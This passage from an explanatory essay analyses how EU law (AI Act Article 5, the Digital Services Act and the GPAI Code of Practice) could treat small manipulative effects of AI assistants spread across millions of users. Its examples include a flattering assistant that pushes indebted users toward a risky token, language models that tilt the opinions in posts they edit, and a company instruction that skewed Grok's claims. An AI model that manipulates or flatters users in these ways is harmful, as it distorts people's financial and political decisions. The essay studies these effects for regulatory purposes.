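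Even a perfect trial would not help an individual complainant much. If 110,000 people buy the token, 10,000 more than would have done so otherwise, the trial shows that at least one buyer in eleven would have decided differently, but not whether the complainant is one of them.

### Slight effects on everyone and grave effects on a few

The flattery could produce the 10,000 extra cases by affecting all users equally or by affecting only the 100,000 who are deep in debt. The table below shows both possibilities.

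| | Effect on everyone | Effect only on people in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of indebted users who buy | Rises from 1.0% to 1.1% | Rises from 10% to 20% |
| Share of other users who buy | Rises from 1.0% to 1.1% | Stays at 0.91% |
| Share of all users who buy | Rises from 1.0% to 1.1% | Rises from 1.0% to 1.1% |
| Extra cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The overall result of a trial cannot distinguish between these situations, but the law may well treat them differently. If the flattery affects everyone equally, 10,000 people still decide differently, and some may lose everything. Many of them were probably already close to buying, so a weak push was enough. The flattery changed their decision without impairing their judgement much, but Article 5(1)(a) requires an appreciable impairment as well as a different decision.

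If the effect falls on people in debt, it doubles their chance of making a ruinous choice. A regulator could plausibly call that an appreciable impairment. The regulator might also rely on Article 5(1)(b), which protects over-indebted people, if it could show that the assistant exploited their situation.

The concentrated effect is also far easier to detect, because a trial among indebted users would need only about 200 people per group instead of 163,000. But a provider may not know which users are in debt, and finding out from their conversations would intrude on their privacy. It could instead invite users to volunteer for a trial, ask them about their finances beforehand and switch off the flattery for half of those in debt.

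Average scores, such as those for loneliness, can hide the fact that some people ended up much worse off, so researchers should also report how many did in each group.

### Small pushes repeated on one person

Small effects can also add up for one person. The Commission's factors for assessing harm include the cumulative effects of several actions, and short-lived effects may matter more if they happen frequently. If an assistant persuades someone to spend €2 every evening, they lose €730 in a year, which could be significant for a person living on benefits. Adding up these losses is consistent with paragraph 91 because the same person bears them all.

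Researchers cannot safely estimate a year's effect by multiplying the result of a one-day trial by 365. Suppose a single push from an assistant leads 0.1% of users to put their savings into a token. If every push has the same chance of working on each person who has not yet bought, about 31% will have bought after a year of daily pushes (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). But if the push works only on a susceptible 0.1%, who all buy on the first day, the total stays at 0.1%. The one-day trial gives the same result in both cases. Researchers can tell which case is closer to the truth only by following the same users over time, along with a control group whose assistant never pushes them.

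### Whether tiny harms add up

Philosophers have long argued about harms that are too small for anyone to notice. In an example by Derek Parfit, a thousand torturers each inflict severe pain on a different victim. Each torturer then switches to turning a dial that very slightly increases the electric current to all thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause as much pain as before. As Sanchez explains, Parfit concluded that they act no less wrongly after the change. On this view, people should ask whether their conduct is part of a pattern that causes harm, as well as what it does in isolation.

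Parfit's example supports adding up all the effects on one victim. If five companies' assistants each push the same indebted man slightly towards buying the same token, the small size of each company's contribution would be a poor excuse. But each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain, so the example does not show that an effect on 10 million people is grave when none of them ends up much worse off.

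Another of Parfit's arguments bears more directly on that question. Some people believe that it is always better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents his reply that repeating this choice would leave everyone worse off. Suppose a hospital has a million patients and, on a million occasions, can give either one of them an extra year or all of them an extra minute. If it always chooses the year, for a different person each time, everyone gains one year. If it always chooses the minute, everyone gains a million minutes, or nearly two years.

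Small losses can add up when the same people bear them again and again, which is a good reason not to ignore small harms as a matter of principle. The argument is weaker for punishing a single company that costs each user €2 once. It fits consumer law better, because consumer authorities can ban a common trick across a whole industry without proving significant harm.

Other philosophers doubt that the individual contributions are harmless. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) starts with an easy case: a factory owner releases poisonous waste into a stream and kills a girl in the village below. When thousands of people each release a little, what each person does wrong is harder to explain. Kagan argues that one of the small contributions must eventually trigger a harm. Each contribution has some chance of being that one, so everyone has a reason not to contribute. Julia Nefsky replies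 that Kagan has not ruled out cases in which no single addition makes a noticeable difference.

Kagan's reasoning works well for the token, because a user either buys it or does not. A slight push on 10 million people will not change what most of them do, but it will lead a few to buy. Nefsky's objection is stronger for harms without a clear threshold, such as gradually becoming lonelier.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticises Parfit for using unrealistic examples and assuming that it is easy to trace how a harm came about, and proposes probabilistic risk assessment instead, which estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. That method is more useful to a regulator, who cannot trace each of the 10,000 extra purchases but can estimate how many there are. Such an estimate can justify precautions, but it does not establish that the assistant appreciably impaired anyone's judgement.

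### The case against adding up small effects

If trivial effects could add up to a breach, almost any popular product would be at risk. In an assistant with 500 million users, a change that raised the rate of harmful choices by 0.01 percentage points would affect 50,000 people. Article 5 would not cover an accidental effect of a new font, for example, because a font is not a manipulative or deceptive technique. But a regulator might describe a slightly warmer tone or an overly optimistic sentence as manipulative, and could then cite an alarming number of affected people.

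The result would also depend on the company's size. Flattery that causes 10,000 extra cases among 10 million users would cause about three at a start-up with 3,000 users. Each user faces the same risk at both companies, and the victims at the start-up are no better off, so it would be strange if the same conduct materially distorted behaviour only at the larger company.

A regulator that adds up the harms would also have to decide how to treat benefits. Suppose the assistant talks 30,000 people out of investing in scams, three times as many as its flattery leads into bad investments. That should not excuse the flattery, because the company could stop flattering people and still warn them about scams. But some benefits come from the same technique as the harms. A warm tone may lead some people to trust bad advice and others to finally see a doctor. Letting these effects cancel out would allow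 a company to harm some users as long as it helped others, while counting only the harms would require regulators to ban many useful products.

It is better for regulators to use the number of people affected for other decisions, such as which assistant to investigate first and how much testing to expect from its provider. The number also matters after a breach, because Article 99 of the AI Act lists it among the factors for setting a fine.

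### When AI edits what people write to each other

Adding up individual effects may understate the total if users influence one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what could happen if many people let AI edit their social media posts, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still tended to tilt the texts in a particular direction, for example for gun control and against atheism.

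The researchers then built a mathematical model of how such a tilt might spread. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited posts of the people who influence them, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ therefore means a stubborn user. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x into

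m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards, and m, between 0 and 1, is higher when the pull is weaker. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually moves by the size of a single edit's average tilt multiplied by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

For example, if the average opinion starts at 0.50, with ν = 0.80, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, a single round of editing moves the average post by 0.03. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average opinion eventually moves by about 0.086. The effect grows because people read tilted posts, change their minds a little and write posts that the AI tilts again.

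Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks. The main one used a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of them had AI edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average tilt from a single edit. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. However, the simulated users accepted every edit, and a large multiple of a very small tilt can still be small. The simulations are a good reason to measure such effects on a real platform, but they are not evidence that the effects have already happened.

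Other simulations suggest that an unbiased model can also shift opinions. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that neutral language models had a considerably stronger effect in groups whose members already agreed, arguably because these users would otherwise have reinforced one another's views. Such a shift might leave people better informed, so a regulator could not infer manipulation from its size.

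A platform may also be able to steer opinion deliberately. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the post's position 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. They traced the difference largely to one instruction from the company, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, they found no statistically significant bias. The sample was small and the posts dated from 2016.

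Article 5 is poorly suited to this kind of influence. Someone who reads an edited post and publishes it has probably not suffered an appreciable impairment, and a slow shift in public opinion is hard to describe as significant harm to anyone's health or finances. Tsirtsis and colleagues think other EU laws are also unlikely to prevent this influence, partly because nobody has yet shown that biased editing affects voting or public debate.

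### Systemic-risk duties and data access

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with scale more directly, by placing extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine.

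By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including negative effects on children, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. The Commission would not have to prove that a particular person made a different decision or suffered significant harm, so it could ask OpenAI about a 0.1-point effect that would be hard to challenge under Article 5. But the DSA has no numerical threshold either, so OpenAI and the Commission may disagree about which effects are large enough to require action.

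They may also disagree about how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that a request for the names of local election candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. This would be a serious gap, because manipulation is more likely in a long conversation than in a list of search results. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. They note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its user base there. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the classification defensible but says the consequences will depend on how the Commission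 applies it.

The designation also gives outside researchers a way to obtain data. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, officially vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and the measures a company takes against them. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly accessible data on the service. Article 40(4) is more useful here because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

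A vetted researcher studying flattery could ask for the results of past A/B tests, broken down by age or by how heavily people use the service. OpenAI might object that the tests concerned conversations rather than search, or that the data would reveal personal information. Providing only totals for large groups would largely resolve the privacy objection. A request for existing data would not help, though, if OpenAI had never run a suitable test.

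Advertising may be easier to examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI plans to let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will have to cover its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable collection of the adverts. Researchers could use the collection to see what companies promoted, but they would need other data to find out whether the assistant's own replies pushed people towards those products.

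### "Harmful manipulation" in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. It applies to the underlying models rather than to finished products such as ChatGPT. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for providers of the most advanced models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large part of the public or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. It refers in particular to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

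Scale is therefore part of the definition, whereas under Article 5 it is only one factor in assessing harm. The Code also treats the number of end-users as a possible source of risk. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate campaign, so they may not cover an assistant that flatters everyone because users rated flattering replies highly.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to test their models, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and continue monitoring after release. They may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros. The ranges would be much more informative. For the flattering assistant, a provider could report between 8,700 and 11,300 extra cases and multiply them by the typical loss. If that loss were €5,000, the total would be roughly €44 million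 to €57 million.

Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers and explain which risks they consider acceptable. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, but may also account for how it tends to behave and how much harm it is likely to cause. A provider that looked only at capability would miss small effects spread across many users. A model may be no more persuasive than its competitors and still cause thousands of extra cases because so many people use it.

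On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It could therefore test a model for harmful manipulation without first finding a user whose decision the model had distorted.
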